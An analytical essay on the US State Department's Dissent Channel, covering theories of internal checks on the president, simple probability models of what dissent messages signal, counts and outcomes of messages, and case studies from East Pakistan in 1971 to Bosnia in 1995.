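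Appointing a devil's advocate is a simpler alternative. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* reviews three decades of research and finds that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity but has serious practical difficulties. Ball's case suggests one of them, since his colleagues could treat his sincere views as a role he was playing.

The weakness of George's proposal is that the president has to run it. A president who wants to hear disagreement may not need a special system, and one who doesn't will let it lapse. Destler (1972) criticised the proposal, and George's reply, *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (1972), cited decisions in which he thought multiple advocacy had helped, including those on Indochina in 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis. If he was right, presidents have sometimes benefited from open argument. But George chose the examples himself, and they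 don't show how to make an unwilling president listen.

The law professor Neal Katyal (2006) argued in *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* that Congress had largely stopped restraining the president, especially after the attacks of September 2001. Since the executive was making the big decisions, it needed internal checks that depended less on the president's goodwill. Career officials could provide them because they stay for a long time and build expertise, but only if their jobs were secure and their agencies had overlapping duties, so that each agency had to convince the others.

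Katyal held up the Foreign Service as a model and described the Dissent Channel as perhaps its most impressive feature. He wrote that people who use it are "often promoted" rather than punished. He gave no figures. Even if he was right, the channel may attract able, confident officers who would have been promoted anyway.

Another part of Katyal's argument is less favorable to the Dissent Channel. He complained that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel both advises the president and settles legal disputes between agencies, which tempts it to tell the president what he wants to hear. He proposed having a separate official settle the disputes, whom the president could still overrule. The Policy Planning Staff has a similar conflict of interest when it replies to dissenters.

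The political scientist William Howell replied to Katyal the same year in *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency* (Howell 2006). He pointed out that presidents fill agencies with like-minded people and move important decisions into the White House, and argued that Katyal had given them no reason to stop favouring advisers who already agreed with them. Even civil servants with secure jobs lack the voters and constitutional powers that members of Congress have. Howell ranked internal checks "fifth-best", behind Congress, the courts, the public and even international organisations. He also reported work with Jon Pevehouse on half a century of foreign policy, in which presidents used military force less often when they faced strong and united opponents in Congress.

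Katyal had already conceded that internal checks were second-best. His better answer is that they can support external ones. He proposed that agencies report more to Congress, and that courts defer to the president's reading of international law only if it had survived real checks within the executive branch. An internal objection would then carry some weight with Congress and the courts. The Dissent Channel mostly lacks this connection because its messages are confidential. Howell's criticism therefore seems stronger against the existing channel than against the system Katyal wanted.

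### How much a leader should learn from one message

In both formal models, leaders already know what their policy does, and an objection can only put pressure on them. Gehlbach identifies this as a gap, since members often know things about an organisation that its leaders don't. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers fills part of that gap.

Suppose a Secretary thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a policy will fail, and that dissent is costly, so few people try it. The chance that somebody sends a dissent message is 0.2 if the policy is bad and 0.02 if it is good. After one message, the Secretary's estimate that the policy will fail should be

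(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.074 ≈ 0.81.

If dissent instead takes little effort or risk, and the chances of a message are 0.6 and 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39.

| | Costly dissent | Cheap dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a message if the policy is bad | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a message if the policy is good | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Estimate of failure after one message | 0.81 | 0.39 |
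| Estimate of failure after no message | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Bad policies that draw no message | 80% | 40% |

When dissent is risky, a message is persuasive because people rarely send one about a good policy. Protecting dissenters encourages more messages but can make each one less informative. However, without protection, four out of five bad policies draw no message, and the Secretary learns almost nothing when none arrives.

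Whether protection weakens the signal depends on who starts writing. If it mainly encourages officers who had good grounds but were afraid, the chance of a message might rise to 0.5 for a bad policy and 0.05 for a sound one. One message would still raise the estimate that the policy is bad to 0.81, and half of the bad policies would now draw one. Fear of reprisal may also select the wrong people, because it deters careful officers with long careers ahead of them, while someone who is about to retire or enjoys a fight may write regardless.

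An agency can ask dissenters for effort without threatening their careers. The State Department's requirement to try ordinary channels first should deter someone with a passing grievance more than someone with a serious case. A message also contains reasons and facts. If an officer reports that a foreign army has stopped paying its soldiers, the Secretary can have the claim checked, so it doesn't matter much how easy the message was to send.

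Several messages together can be strong evidence even when each one is weak. In the channel where dissent is easy, six messages from people who reached their views independently would raise the estimate to about 0.83. Six signatures on one message are weaker evidence, because some signers may be trusting the author instead of judging for themselves.

This assumes the Secretary has an open mind. If he had initially put the chance of failure at only 0.03, one message in the costly channel would raise his estimate to about 0.24, and he might reasonably continue the policy. Officials who have staked their reputations on a policy, as Thomson described, may revise their estimates even less.

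### Staying to use the channel or leaving publicly

The diplomat herself has to compare the channel's chance of success with that of a public resignation. Another illustrative calculation helps here. Call the chance that she changes the policy by staying and using the channel p, and the chance that she changes it by resigning publicly q. Let h be the harm done by her staying, measured as a fraction of what the policy change would be worth. Leaving aside her personal costs, staying is better when

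p > q + h.

| Harm from staying (h) | Needed chance of influence if resigning has a 2% chance | Needed chance of influence if resigning has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 2% | above 10% |
| 3% | above 5% | above 13% |
| 10% | above 12% | above 20% |

Each point of harm raises the threshold by one point. When both routes are unlikely to succeed, a fairly small harm can determine which is better. The next section examines what dissent messages have achieved, which gives some idea of whether a p of 5% or 12% is realistic.

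The harm is hard to estimate, partly because somebody else may do her job if she leaves. If her successor would write the same talking points just as well, her staying does little to help the policy, and h is close to zero. If she is unusually good at calming critics, like Thomson's colleague, h could be large. Some people think it is wrong to take part in a bad policy even if a replacement would do the same, and they would set h higher. Useful work on other matters lowers h and can make it negative.

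An official can also use the channel first and resign publicly if it fails. Suppose that each month of staying does harm equal to 1% of the value of the policy change, that a reply takes three months, and that a public resignation has a 2% chance of working whether she resigns now or after the reply. Using the channel first is then better than resigning at once if the channel has a chance of just over 3%. If the reply disappoints her and she stays for two years in all without resigning publicly, the harm reaches 24%, and the channel would have needed a 26% chance of success to match resigning at once. In the effectiveness trap she may never consider that figure, because each month she decides only whether to stay for one more.

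## The archive: how often the channel was used and what came of the messages

Diplomats rarely use the Dissent Channel. In the cases where outsiders know the outcome, policy seldom changed, and the clearest successes were on small matters.

### How many messages there were

Berndt and Holzer report the fullest count, 404 messages from 1972 to 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. In a November 1984 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the journalist Kai Bird counted 123 since 1971, including 28 in 1977. The Congressional Research Service, citing internal sources, reports more than 200 between 1971 and 1995. That figure probably comes from Warren Christopher, then Secretary of State, who said in August 1995 that the department had received "well over 200". The National Security Archive, a research library, quotes his statement in its *Complaint* (2017), part of its lawsuit against the department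 for the messages.

The totals are compatible. About seven messages a year would have raised the total from 123 in late 1984 to more than 200 by mid-1995, and about nine a year after that would have raised it to 404 in 2017. The often-repeated claim that staff used the channel 123 times in its first four decades can't be right if the total had passed 200 by 1995. Bird gave the same number for the first 13 years, so somebody probably applied his total to 40.

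It is less clear why the counts for 1977 differ, but the lower one may leave out some messages from one officer, Arthur Purcell, a labour specialist in Melbourne. He may have sent up to a dozen that year, over a third of the record total. Several were reports on Australian unions that his embassy had refused to forward, and another was a protest about his own evaluation. Other early messages reported waste or fraud, so the early totals cover more kinds of complaint than the later ones.

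By any of these counts, employees rarely use the channel. The State Department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service, so nine messages a year would be about one for every 2,800 employees.

### What happened to the policies

The table below covers 22 cases with reported outcomes, counting several messages on one subject as a single case. "Changed" means officials did what the author asked, and "modified" means they did part of it. "Reconsidered" means leaders seriously discussed a change but kept the main policy, at least at first. Most of the cases before 1985 come from Bird, who interviewed dozens of people over six months.

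| Subject of the message | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to American drivers on the Pan American Highway in Panama (before 1985) | Changed | Officials put up warning signs |
| Ban on voting for new United Nations spending (1984) | Modified | The ban stayed, but the UN ambassador could allow exceptions |
| Bosnia (1992) | Modified, if the message deserves the credit | Some people credit it as an impetus to the Dayton peace accords of 1995 |
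| Vote to seat the Khmer Rouge at the UN (late 1970s) | Reconsidered | The Secretary of State changed his mind, then changed it back |
| Response to Chile over a political murder in Washington (1979) | Reconsidered | The department adopted several proposals; the president chose mild sanctions |
| Divided authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan (David Holmes, 2013) | Reconsidered | Leaders reportedly reassessed the arrangement; a later administration ended the special representative's post |
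| Bombing of North Vietnam (1972) | Unchanged | The bombing policy continued |
| Killings in Burundi (July 1972) | Unchanged | The department defended its policy; Nixon took a harder line that autumn |
| Improper requests from members of Congress (Honduras, 1974) | Unchanged | The department called its existing guidance adequate |
| Renewed relations with Sudan (1975) | Unchanged | The author got what his ambassador called a "typically mealy-mouthed response" |
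| Camp David accords (late 1970s) | Unchanged | The policy continued |
| Warning that Poland was about to impose martial law (1981) | Unchanged | Poland imposed it shortly afterwards, and nobody answered the message |
| Sanctions on Poland (1983) | Unchanged | Officials argued over whether the reply was good enough |
| Political strategy in Iraq (Joseph Cassidy, about 2008) | Unchanged | Somebody reportedly raised it at the National Security Council |
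| The Persian Gulf; relations with West Germany; a bill to bar aid to an unfriendly country (three cases, before 1985) | Unchanged | No policy change followed |
| East Pakistan (1971); Cyprus (1974); the Iraq war (2003–04); Syria (2016); the travel ban (2017) (five cases) | Unchanged | The policies continued |

In the two clearest successes, on the highway signs and the UN votes, the authors wanted officials to carry out a policy differently, not to abandon it. The officer who wrote about the UN votes also had a powerful ally in Elliott Abrams, an assistant secretary. Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary who had imposed the ban, objected strenuously to the message. The dispute went twice to two of the department's most senior officials and ended in a compromise.

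The junior officers who opposed seating the Khmer Rouge had similar help. Donald McHenry, who later became ambassador to the UN, disagreed with them but thought their argument deserved a serious debate, so he helped them redraft it. The new version persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, but officials in the East Asia bureau later talked him out of it. In both cases, somebody senior made sure the message got a real hearing. Dissenters probably have a better chance if they find such a person before sending anything.

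These cases can be used to estimate p, the chance that a diplomat changes a policy by staying and using the channel. Three of the 22 policies changed at least partly, or 14%. But a diplomat who is thinking of resigning presumably cares about something bigger than road signs or UN budget votes. Without those two cases, there is one success in 20, or 5%, and it is the disputed one, Bosnia. If Holmes's case also counts as a success, the rate is 10%.

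The earlier calculation assumed that a public resignation had a 2% chance of success. On that assumption, p had to exceed 5% if staying did a little harm and 12% if it did more. The record shows one success in 20 cases, or 5%, which is roughly the lower threshold and well short of the higher one. These estimates are very rough. Even if the 20 cases were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. Some of the policies might also have changed without a message, so p could be lower than the success rate.

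The sample isn't random, and it is biased in both directions. Leaked messages tend to concern famous policies that a president is committed to, so they make the channel look weak. Routine messages rarely reach the press, though according to Berndt and Holzer, those on bilateral relations and consular affairs were the largest group in the 1990s. For example, a consular officer who got a visa procedure changed would probably not appear in the table.

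Award citations make the channel look more effective. The diplomats' union gives four awards a year for constructive dissent, and it has no reason to choose someone whose message was mistaken or had no effect. Many of the awards are for arguments made in ordinary work rather than through the channel, and the union doesn't receive the dissent messages. A citation like Holmes's is therefore good evidence that someone dissented, but weaker evidence that the dissent caused what followed.

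Memory can distort the record too. Bird's sources were recalling episodes up to 12 years old, and people probably remember a dramatic failure over Vietnam better than a small adjustment to an embassy's instructions. A dissenter whose advice was ignored may also remember a mild reply as an insulting one.

### The declassified messages and their replies

The replies are a better test because they show how leaders responded to the arguments put to them. The department kept almost all of them secret for decades. In response to a 1997 request from the Archive, it eventually released 72 documents in whole or in part and withheld about 530 as internal deliberations. A June 2016 law stopped agencies from withholding records on that ground if they were at least 25 years old when requested. According to its complaint, the Archive made a new request the same day and sued ten months later. The department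 then released messages and replies from the channel's first two decades.

One of the messages was about Burundi, where the government, dominated by members of the Tutsi minority, began killing Hutus in large numbers after an uprising by Hutu rebels in the spring of 1972. On 7 July an officer at the embassy in Honduras objected to what he called a "policy of non-intervention". The State Department (1972) replied 13 days later with a detailed letter from William Cargo, the director of its planning staff. He wrote that the United States had sent $80,000 in relief supplies but had suspended further aid once it became clear that the distribution was depriving the Hutus. He said the United States had little influence in Burundi because its only aid programme there was worth $35,000 a year and American missionaries had long worked with the Hutus. It had therefore asked African leaders to intervene,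 he said, but only President Mobutu of Zaire had sent an envoy.

In the letter, Cargo responds to the officer's complaint and gives him information he may not have had, but accepts none of his criticism. He concluded that the government was "doing the maximum within its limited capabilities". The drafting line lists someone from the Africa bureau, and the head of that bureau approved the text, so the people responsible for the policy helped to write its defence.

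Later events make Cargo's conclusion look wrong. That autumn, according to State Department (1972) papers, Nixon directed the department to call in Burundi's ambassador, express the president's outrage and explain that relations could not be normal until the government's treatment of human rights changed. In December, Kissinger (1972), in *IBRD Loan to Burundi*, passed on Nixon's order that the American representative at the World Bank deplore the "genocide", though the United States would not oppose the loan. Neither step required an aid programme or much influence in Burundi, and the department could have proposed both in July. Taylor, in *The U.S. response to the Burundi Genocide of 1972*, found that the genocidal nature of the killings was apparent to the American embassy by 26 May, so the department also had reason to know how serious they were.

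Other dissenters got much less of an answer. In *U.S. Government Responsibility for My Lai*, Peaslee (1972) accused the government of failing to take effective steps against American atrocities in Vietnam. Alexander Peaslee was the senior officer at the consulate in Halifax, Canada, and was retiring at 50 after 29 years of government service. Retiring officers no longer had to write to the Secretary explaining why they were leaving, so he used the Dissent Channel instead. He wanted every Foreign Service officer to receive his message. Eleven days later Cargo wrote to his home address to acknowledge it. Cargo told him which senior officials had been informed and said the department would keep restricting access to the message because the channel was for "internal expression of views". He did not mention My Lai or Vietnam. Peaslee did not propose a detailed alternative policy, but he had cited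 veterans' testimony about torture and murder, and Cargo could at least have addressed that.

In 1974 the embassy in Honduras reported "blatantly illegal" requests connected with visits by members of Congress. These included smuggling gemstones in the diplomatic pouch, which customs officers may not open, and finding female companions for the visitors. According to History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed*, the department answered that its guidance on congressional travel was adequate. This was a poor answer to an allegation of crime, since better guidance may not have helped when the visitors were asking staff to ignore the law.

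The 1979 message on Chile got a warmer reception. Three years earlier, a car bomb in Washington had killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. Four officials argued that the Chilean dictator, Augusto Pinochet, had probably ordered the attack. They wanted the United States to blame him publicly, withdraw its ambassador and press the Chilean military to remove him. The acting head of Policy Planning called their memorandum "thoughtful" and promised a formal response, but the National Security Archive (2019) has not found one in the department's files. The department adopted several of their recommendations, but officials elsewhere in the government resisted strong measures. President Carter, who had the final decision, settled on a small cut in embassy staff, a suspension of joint naval exercises and a statement of disapproval.

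Of these four messages, only the one on Burundi has a surviving reply that addresses its argument in any detail. This seems to fit the safety-valve account better than the influence account, though four messages are a small sample.

John Reinertson, who chaired the Open Forum in 1983 and 1984, tried to improve the replies. He thought the answer to the message on sanctions against Poland was inadequate and wrote directly to the Secretary about it. A special assistant to the head of Policy Planning complained that Reinertson was commenting on substantive policy without clearing his memo with the office. Reinertson maintained that the regulations gave him every right to make sure dissenters got adequate replies.

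A group within the Open Forum then drew up 17 proposals, which Bird describes. The group wanted the forum moved out from under Policy Planning, dissent messages printed in the forum's classified journal, and a promise that the Secretary would read the messages, which it claimed he never saw. It wrote that diplomats had come to see the channel as "merely a management tool" for letting people vent. This is the safety-valve account, given here by members of the forum that was supposed to monitor the channel.

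### Influence that comes later

Berndt and Holzer's claim that messages sometimes influence how leaders think years later doesn't contradict Bird. Bird asked whether the policy changed, while Berndt and Holzer count a message as having an impact if it added a perspective to a discussion or prompted a review. A message can easily do either without changing the policy. They also draw on recent messages that Bird could not have known about.

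Later influence is hard to confirm. Burundi looks like a promising case because policy moved in the dissenter's direction within months. A record of an official citing the July message when recommending a tougher line would be good evidence of influence. But the surviving papers quoted above describe Nixon's own outrage and do not mention the officer in Honduras. Without that kind of link, almost any failed message could get credit for a later change that happened for other reasons.

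Berndt and Holzer also describe some of the old messages as prescient, including one from June 1978 about Zaire. Its author, a political counsellor, argued that Mobutu's regime was too corrupt to reform and would "sooner or later, be overthrown". He proposed working with Belgium and France to remove Mobutu, or else reducing the American presence. Mobutu fell only in 1997, well after the Cold War had ended. The counsellor gave no date, so his forecast was hard to get wrong. If he was right, his message is an example of good advice that failed to change policy.

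Outsiders will have to wait for any better evidence in the classified files, because a request made in October 2026 can use the 25-year rule only for dissent messages written by October 2001. Even when a message has leaked, the reply can stay secret. The National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021) reported in November 2021 that the department had not released or confirmed the existence of any reply to a message that January about the attack on the Capitol.

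### Why so few people use it

Diplomats sent about 30 dissent messages in 1977 but only five in 1983, and three in 1984 by the time Bird published his article. Alfred Atherton, who was in charge of the department's personnel, told Bird that the decline might represent "the success of the system". On this view, officials in Washington already consider many opinions when they draft papers for the Secretary, so fewer people need a special channel. Reinertson thought that "fear is fairly pervasive" and a major cause of the decline. Michael Armacost, the under secretary for political affairs, said he didn't know whether orthodoxy or fear of the consequences explained it.

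Fear probably explains more of that fall than better debate does. Many officers told Bird that they were afraid to use the channel, and the Foreign Service Grievance Board had found in 1978 that department officials had penalised Purcell for using it. Atherton's explanation also fits officials in Washington better than those abroad. One country desk officer admitted that he did not read cables from the embassies when he was busy. Purcell's many messages inflate the 1977 total, but without them it would still be at least three times the 1983 total.

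Fear is a weaker explanation for the channel's low use over half a century. Even with Blinken's encouragement, only about a dozen messages arrived in a year. Some staff may have remained afraid despite that encouragement, but most probably had easier ways to object. Berndt and Holzer write that most dissent happens in meetings, memos and ordinary cables. Thomas Boyatt, the Cyprus dissenter, later let his staff send cables he disagreed with and added a paragraph giving his view. When a political counsellor blocked another officer's cable, the officer gave it to the ambassador as a memo, and the ambassador sent it under his own name.

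This depends on the ambassador allowing it. Phil Kaplan, a senior official in Policy Planning, told Bird that an embassy's assessment carries the ambassador's name, so "there can only be one view". An officer working for someone like Kaplan needs the Dissent Channel more than one working for Boyatt, but she may also have more to fear from using it.

Some people avoid the channel because they think it is useless. An officer in the East Asia bureau called it "a crock" and advised anyone who felt strongly to put pressure on the ambassador in person. This belief can be hard to separate from fear, since a small career risk is enough to deter someone who expects a message to achieve nothing. Protection against reprisal would help people who are afraid, but those who think nobody will listen need to see messages make a difference, which is difficult when the department keeps them secret.

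The officials who run the channel can also affect how safe it seems. By March 2018, Talking Points Memo's *State Dept. Officials Accused Of Retaliation Handle Internal ‘Dissent Channel’* had reported that two officials who handled dissent messages, Brian Hook and Edward Lacey, appeared in emails about sidelining a career employee because of her political views. The emails didn't concern a dissent message, but an officer who had read about them might reasonably hesitate to send objections to the same two people.

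## Cases of internal dissent over East Pakistan, Cyprus, Cambodia and Bosnia

The cases of East Pakistan, Cyprus, Cambodia and Bosnia show more of what happened between the objection and the decision than a count of outcomes, which doesn't explain why leaders rejected a message. The Bosnia case also casts doubt on the only major success in the count.

### East Pakistan, 1971

In 1971 Pakistan had two wings, with India between them. The western wing held most of the power, although more people lived in the east. In December 1970 the Awami League, the main Bengali party, won 167 of the east's 169 seats and a majority in the national assembly, according to *The Tilt* (Sajit Gandhi, 2002), a collection of declassified American documents. The military ruler, General Yahya Khan, postponed the assembly on 1 March 1971 and sent the army against the Bengalis on the night of 25 March.

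In a 1989 oral history interview excerpted in ADST's *Our Government Has Evidenced Moral Bankruptcy* (2014), Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, recalled that the embassy in Islamabad thought the postponement shrewd. He told Washington that he was watching Pakistan begin to break up, and Washington answered "Please no more hyperbole." He didn't foresee the crackdown, because he thought one would only hasten the breakup.

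His staff then reported what they could see and check. On 28 March Blood described a "reign of terror" and evidence that soldiers were singling out Hindus and Awami League supporters. Two days later he passed on an American's account of soldiers shooting students at Dhaka University, and on 31 March he estimated that 4,000 to 6,000 people had died. American doctors had gone to rural Catholic missions to treat Hindu villagers who had fled there from army machine guns.

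Senior leaders knew much of this before anyone dissented. On 28 March, a White House aide told Kissinger about the terror. The next day Kenneth Keating, the ambassador to India, urged the government to "promptly, publicly, and prominently deplore" the brutality. A memo of 3 April in *South Asia Crisis, 1971*, the State Department's volume of records, shows that Rogers gave Nixon Blood's estimate of the dead. So a dissent could add little to what leaders already knew.

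The dissenters sent their telegram on 6 April. They accused the US government of failing to denounce atrocities or forcefully protect American citizens, and of "bending over backwards to placate" Yahya's government. They wrote that the word genocide applied. They asked for a change of policy but left specific proposals for a later telegram, so the first message leaders read was almost entirely criticism.

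Accounts differ on how many people signed. Berndt and Holzer write of seven staff, and ADST counts 29 colleagues besides Blood. The State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State* lists 20 names, so 20 should be the correct number. Nine specialists in Washington, seven of them from the bureau that covered South Asia, wrote to Rogers the same day to support the telegram. The figure of 29 may come from adding these nine to the 20 signers, and the figure of seven from confusing the seven bureau specialists with the signers.

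Blood did not draft or sign the telegram. He added that he agreed with it but thought it inappropriate to sign while he was in charge of the consulate. He also argued that the Bengalis would probably win independence and that it would be foolish to lose their goodwill by backing the "likely loser".

The telegram reached Washington at about five in the morning. At 9:35 Secretary of State Rogers telephoned Kissinger, who had not seen it, and called it "miserable" and "inexcusable", although his department had promised officers six weeks earlier that they could dissent without fear. Rogers expected a leak and said the department was trying to get the copies back. Kissinger promised not to pass the telegram to Nixon before the president's speech the next day. Both men doubted the reports of atrocities, and Kissinger recalled an earlier claim of 1,000 bodies when investigators couldn't find 20.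 Neither suggested reconsidering the policy.

The reply went out within a day, much faster than later rules require. Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary for the region, drafted it and Rogers approved it. Sisco wrote that reports of atrocities conflicted. He also listed the department's public statements on the crisis, none of which dealt with the atrocities reported from Dhaka.

Policy did not change. On 28 April Nixon wrote on an options paper, "To all hands. Don't squeeze Yahya at this time". On 10 May he told Pakistani officials that he would do nothing to embarrass Yahya. By mid-May the State Department was suggesting that its ambassador in Islamabad mention the growing concern in Congress, the press and the public, as *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* shows. The dissenters may have contributed to that concern, because their telegram leaked and Blood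 expected Americans evacuated from Dhaka to complain to Congress and reporters. If so, they had some influence through people outside the government.

The dissenters probably didn't know the main reason for the policy, which was that Yahya was carrying messages between Washington and Beijing. Kissinger later wrote that the administration kept quiet to protect "our sole channel to China". Kissinger made his secret visit to Beijing in July. An officer in Dhaka who had known about the approach to China could have argued that it would survive some public criticism of Yahya. Nixon also liked Yahya. Kissinger told Keating in June that the president had "a special feeling" for the Pakistani leader.

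In the same conversation Kissinger said that East Pakistan would eventually become independent, as Blood had predicted. Joseph Farland, the ambassador in Islamabad, had also come to agree, writing on 6 April that Yahya had probably made the breakup of Pakistan inevitable. The policy still did not change. Bangladesh won its independence in December after India entered the war. Someone in New Delhi sent another dissent on 15 December, the day before Pakistani forces in the east surrendered, and the National Security Archive's *Some Adjustment of U.S. Policy in the South Asian Crisis* dates the department's reply to 10 January 1972.

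Blood did succeed on one matter through ordinary channels. He recommended evacuating families and non-essential staff, and Washington somewhat reluctantly agreed. It called the evacuation a "thinning out" and accepted Pakistan's demand that the evacuees use Pakistan's national airline. Leaders could accept advice about the safety of Americans without giving up anything they wanted from Yahya.

Blood left Dhaka in June after Nixon had him transferred. Sisco blamed him for the leak, or at least for giving the telegram too low a classification, and Kissinger suspected that the consulate had chosen a low classification so that more people would see it. Blood denied this and remembered using the highest marking his staff were accustomed to, Secret with limited distribution. The surviving copy is marked Confidential, and officials in Washington added the limit on distribution. Blood's memory seems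 to have been wrong, but carelessness would explain the low classification as well as a planned leak would.

In Blood's evaluation, Sidney Sober, the embassy's second-in-command and a friend of Blood's, wrote that Blood had encouraged Americans in Dhaka to criticise their government. Blood disputed this, saying they had needed no encouragement. Back in Washington, he found that nearly everyone he met in the State Department agreed with him. He won an award for dissent, which Rogers had to present. He never became an ambassador, which he discusses in his full interview with ADST. The American embassy in Dhaka named its library after him in 2005, the year after he died.

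### Cyprus, 1974

In 1974 a Greek-led coup in Cyprus prompted a Turkish invasion. Thousands of people died, including the American ambassador. Thomas Boyatt, who directed the State Department's work on the island, wrote a dissent memo after much of the harm had already happened. He criticised a policy based on judgements he called "divorced from reality" and argued that it had failed to prevent a foreseeable disaster.

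Boyatt was better placed than the officers in Dhaka because he worked in Washington and was the department's specialist on Cyprus. But Kissinger had become Secretary of State in 1973, so the Dissent Channel led to the man whose policy Boyatt was attacking. To accept Boyatt's argument, Kissinger would have had to admit that he had contributed to a catastrophe.

According to Kai Bird's article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, Boyatt lost his post within days. He waited five months for a reply, which only confirmed that the memo had arrived. The timing suggests that he was removed because of the memo. The evidence is weaker than in the case of Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Melbourne, because no grievance board ruled on Boyatt's removal, and a Secretary might have wanted a new director after such a failure anyway.

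In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed Boyatt's memo. Kissinger argued that handing it over would be a disservice to diplomats who had written in confidence, and he persuaded the committee to accept an "amalgamation" of several memos instead. Boyatt told POGO that the Policy Planning Staff had cut his text into pieces and mixed them with "other drivel" to disguise it. Members could read some of the criticism but couldn't tell which parts came from the official who had been in charge of Cyprus, which mattered because a specialist's objection to his own department's policy is much harder to dismiss than an anonymous one.

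Confidentiality did little for Boyatt, because Kissinger already knew what he had written and Boyatt had already lost his post. It may have done more for other diplomats, who could expect the department to resist when Congress asked for their messages. Boyatt kept the memo in-house partly out of concern for later dissenters, though he has written that the decision is not "easy to live with".

It's unclear how much he gave up. If he had gone to Congress before the invasion, members might have pressed Kissinger to change course while that could still help. Disclosure after the invasion would have been too late to prevent the disaster, but it could have affected how Congress judged Kissinger and perhaps what it did about Turkey. A committee prepared to issue a subpoena would at least have read the memo closely.

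Boyatt's career recovered after Kissinger left the department, and he became an ambassador. This suggests that the damage depended on who was Secretary rather than on a lasting reputation as a troublemaker. A diplomat early in her career may be able to wait for a new Secretary, but by then the policy she objects to may have done its harm.

### The Khmer Rouge seat at the United Nations

Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, under whom well over a million Cambodians had died. The United Nations then had to decide whether the ousted regime's delegation should keep the country's seat. The Carter administration decided to vote to let it do so, and a group of junior officers at the American mission to the UN drafted a dissent, probably in 1979.

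Everyone in the argument knew what the Khmer Rouge had done, and the dissenters had no secret information to add. The two sides disagreed about how much weight to give that record. The officials who wanted to keep the delegation seated thought removing it would alienate friendly governments in Southeast Asia and reward Vietnam for its invasion. One diplomat who later described the episode to Bird agreed with those officials, while an aide to Richard Holbrooke, the assistant secretary who ran the East Asia bureau, agreed with the dissenters.

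The message briefly persuaded Secretary Vance, partly because Donald McHenry helped redraft it and partly because the officers' request was simple. Vance could reverse a vote with a single instruction, without admitting that years of policy had been wrong.

The bureau then put pressure on Vance, and in the diplomat's words it "took some real arguing" to win him back. The officers had no part in this later argument. A dissenter sends one message and waits for a reply, while the bureau responsible for the policy can see the Secretary repeatedly. McHenry could perhaps have spoken for the officers, but he didn't share their view. They needed a sponsor who agreed with them and could still argue their case to Vance when Holbrooke's people came back.

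Bird is the only source for this account, and he relied on officials' memories about five years after the events. Vance may already have been uneasy about the vote before the message reached him, in which case the message gave him a reason to act on his doubts. Even so, this is the best evidence among the four cases that a dissent message can change a Secretary's mind, if only briefly. Bird did not name the officers or report that anyone punished them.

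### Bosnia, 1992 to 1995

War broke out in Bosnia in April 1992. That year several Foreign Service officers used the Dissent Channel to protest that the United States was failing to act while Serb forces killed and expelled Bosnian Muslims. Other officials objected in ordinary meetings and memos, and some resigned in protest in 1992 and 1993. Admirers of the Dissent Channel have credited the officers' message with helping bring about the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in November 1995.

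The three-year gap weakens this claim. The officers wrote to the administration of George H. W. Bush, which left office in January 1993 without intervening. Bill Clinton had called for tougher action during his campaign, so he didn't need a dissent message to suggest it. In May 1993 his Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, proposed to European governments lifting the arms embargo on the Bosnian government and bombing Serb forces. Britain and France, which had peacekeepers in Bosnia, objected, and the administration dropped the plan. By then the main obstacles were the allies' opposition, which a good argument from American diplomats could not remove, and Clinton's reluctance to act alone or send ground troops, which such arguments had not overcome.

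What changed over the next two years was mostly the war itself:

| Date | Event | How it made a settlement likelier |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | A shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market | NATO threatened air strikes unless Serb forces pulled back their heavy weapons |
| March 1994 | American diplomats brokered peace between Bosnia's Croats and its government | The two could fight Serb forces together |
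| July 1995 | Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica | The existing policy became much harder to defend |
| August 1995 | Croatia's army recaptured most of the land that Serbs held there | The Serbs' military position weakened |
| Late August 1995 | A second shelling of the market killed 43 people, and NATO began a bombing campaign | Serb leaders had more reason to negotiate |

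Clinton had also promised to send American troops to help the UN peacekeepers leave if they had to withdraw. By the summer of 1995 a withdrawal looked possible, so continuing the old policy could have put Americans in danger without ending the war. Congress was voting to lift the arms embargo as well. These pressures, unlike a message from 1992, explain why the United States acted in 1995 and not in 1993.

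Diplomats who had argued for force since 1992 may still have made it seem more reasonable by the time events discredited the alternatives. This would be the delayed influence that Berndt and Holzer describe. But reporters, refugees and members of Congress were making similar arguments in public, and officials who resigned could join them. Any effect those former officials had would count in favour of resigning rather than using the dissent channel.

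The channel seems to have carried few messages about Bosnia. Berndt and Holzer report that more than a third of dissents in the 1990s were about Europe, partly because of NATO's expansion and the Balkan wars. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the department received nine messages on all subjects in 1994 and six in 1995. At those rates, perhaps two to four a year concerned Europe, and not all would have been about Bosnia.

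Bosnia was the only success among the 20 larger cases counted earlier. Without it there are none, unless one counts David Holmes's message on Afghanistan and Pakistan. Even if those 20 cases were a random sample, which they aren't, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. So these cases don't rule out a dissent message changing an important policy, but there is no well-documented example of one doing so.

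### What made a difference

A senior sponsor seems to help, but only when the person deciding is open to persuasion. Blood endorsed the Dhaka telegram, nine specialists in Washington backed it, and two ambassadors wanted their government to express concern. None of this moved Nixon, who had a strong reason to protect Yahya. Vance had no comparable commitment on the Cambodian seat, and one sponsor who didn't agree with the dissenters was enough to get their argument a real hearing. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially when people remember them because they were dramatic. But the archive's two successes on smaller matters, highway signs and UN budget votes, also fit, because no senior official cared much about either.

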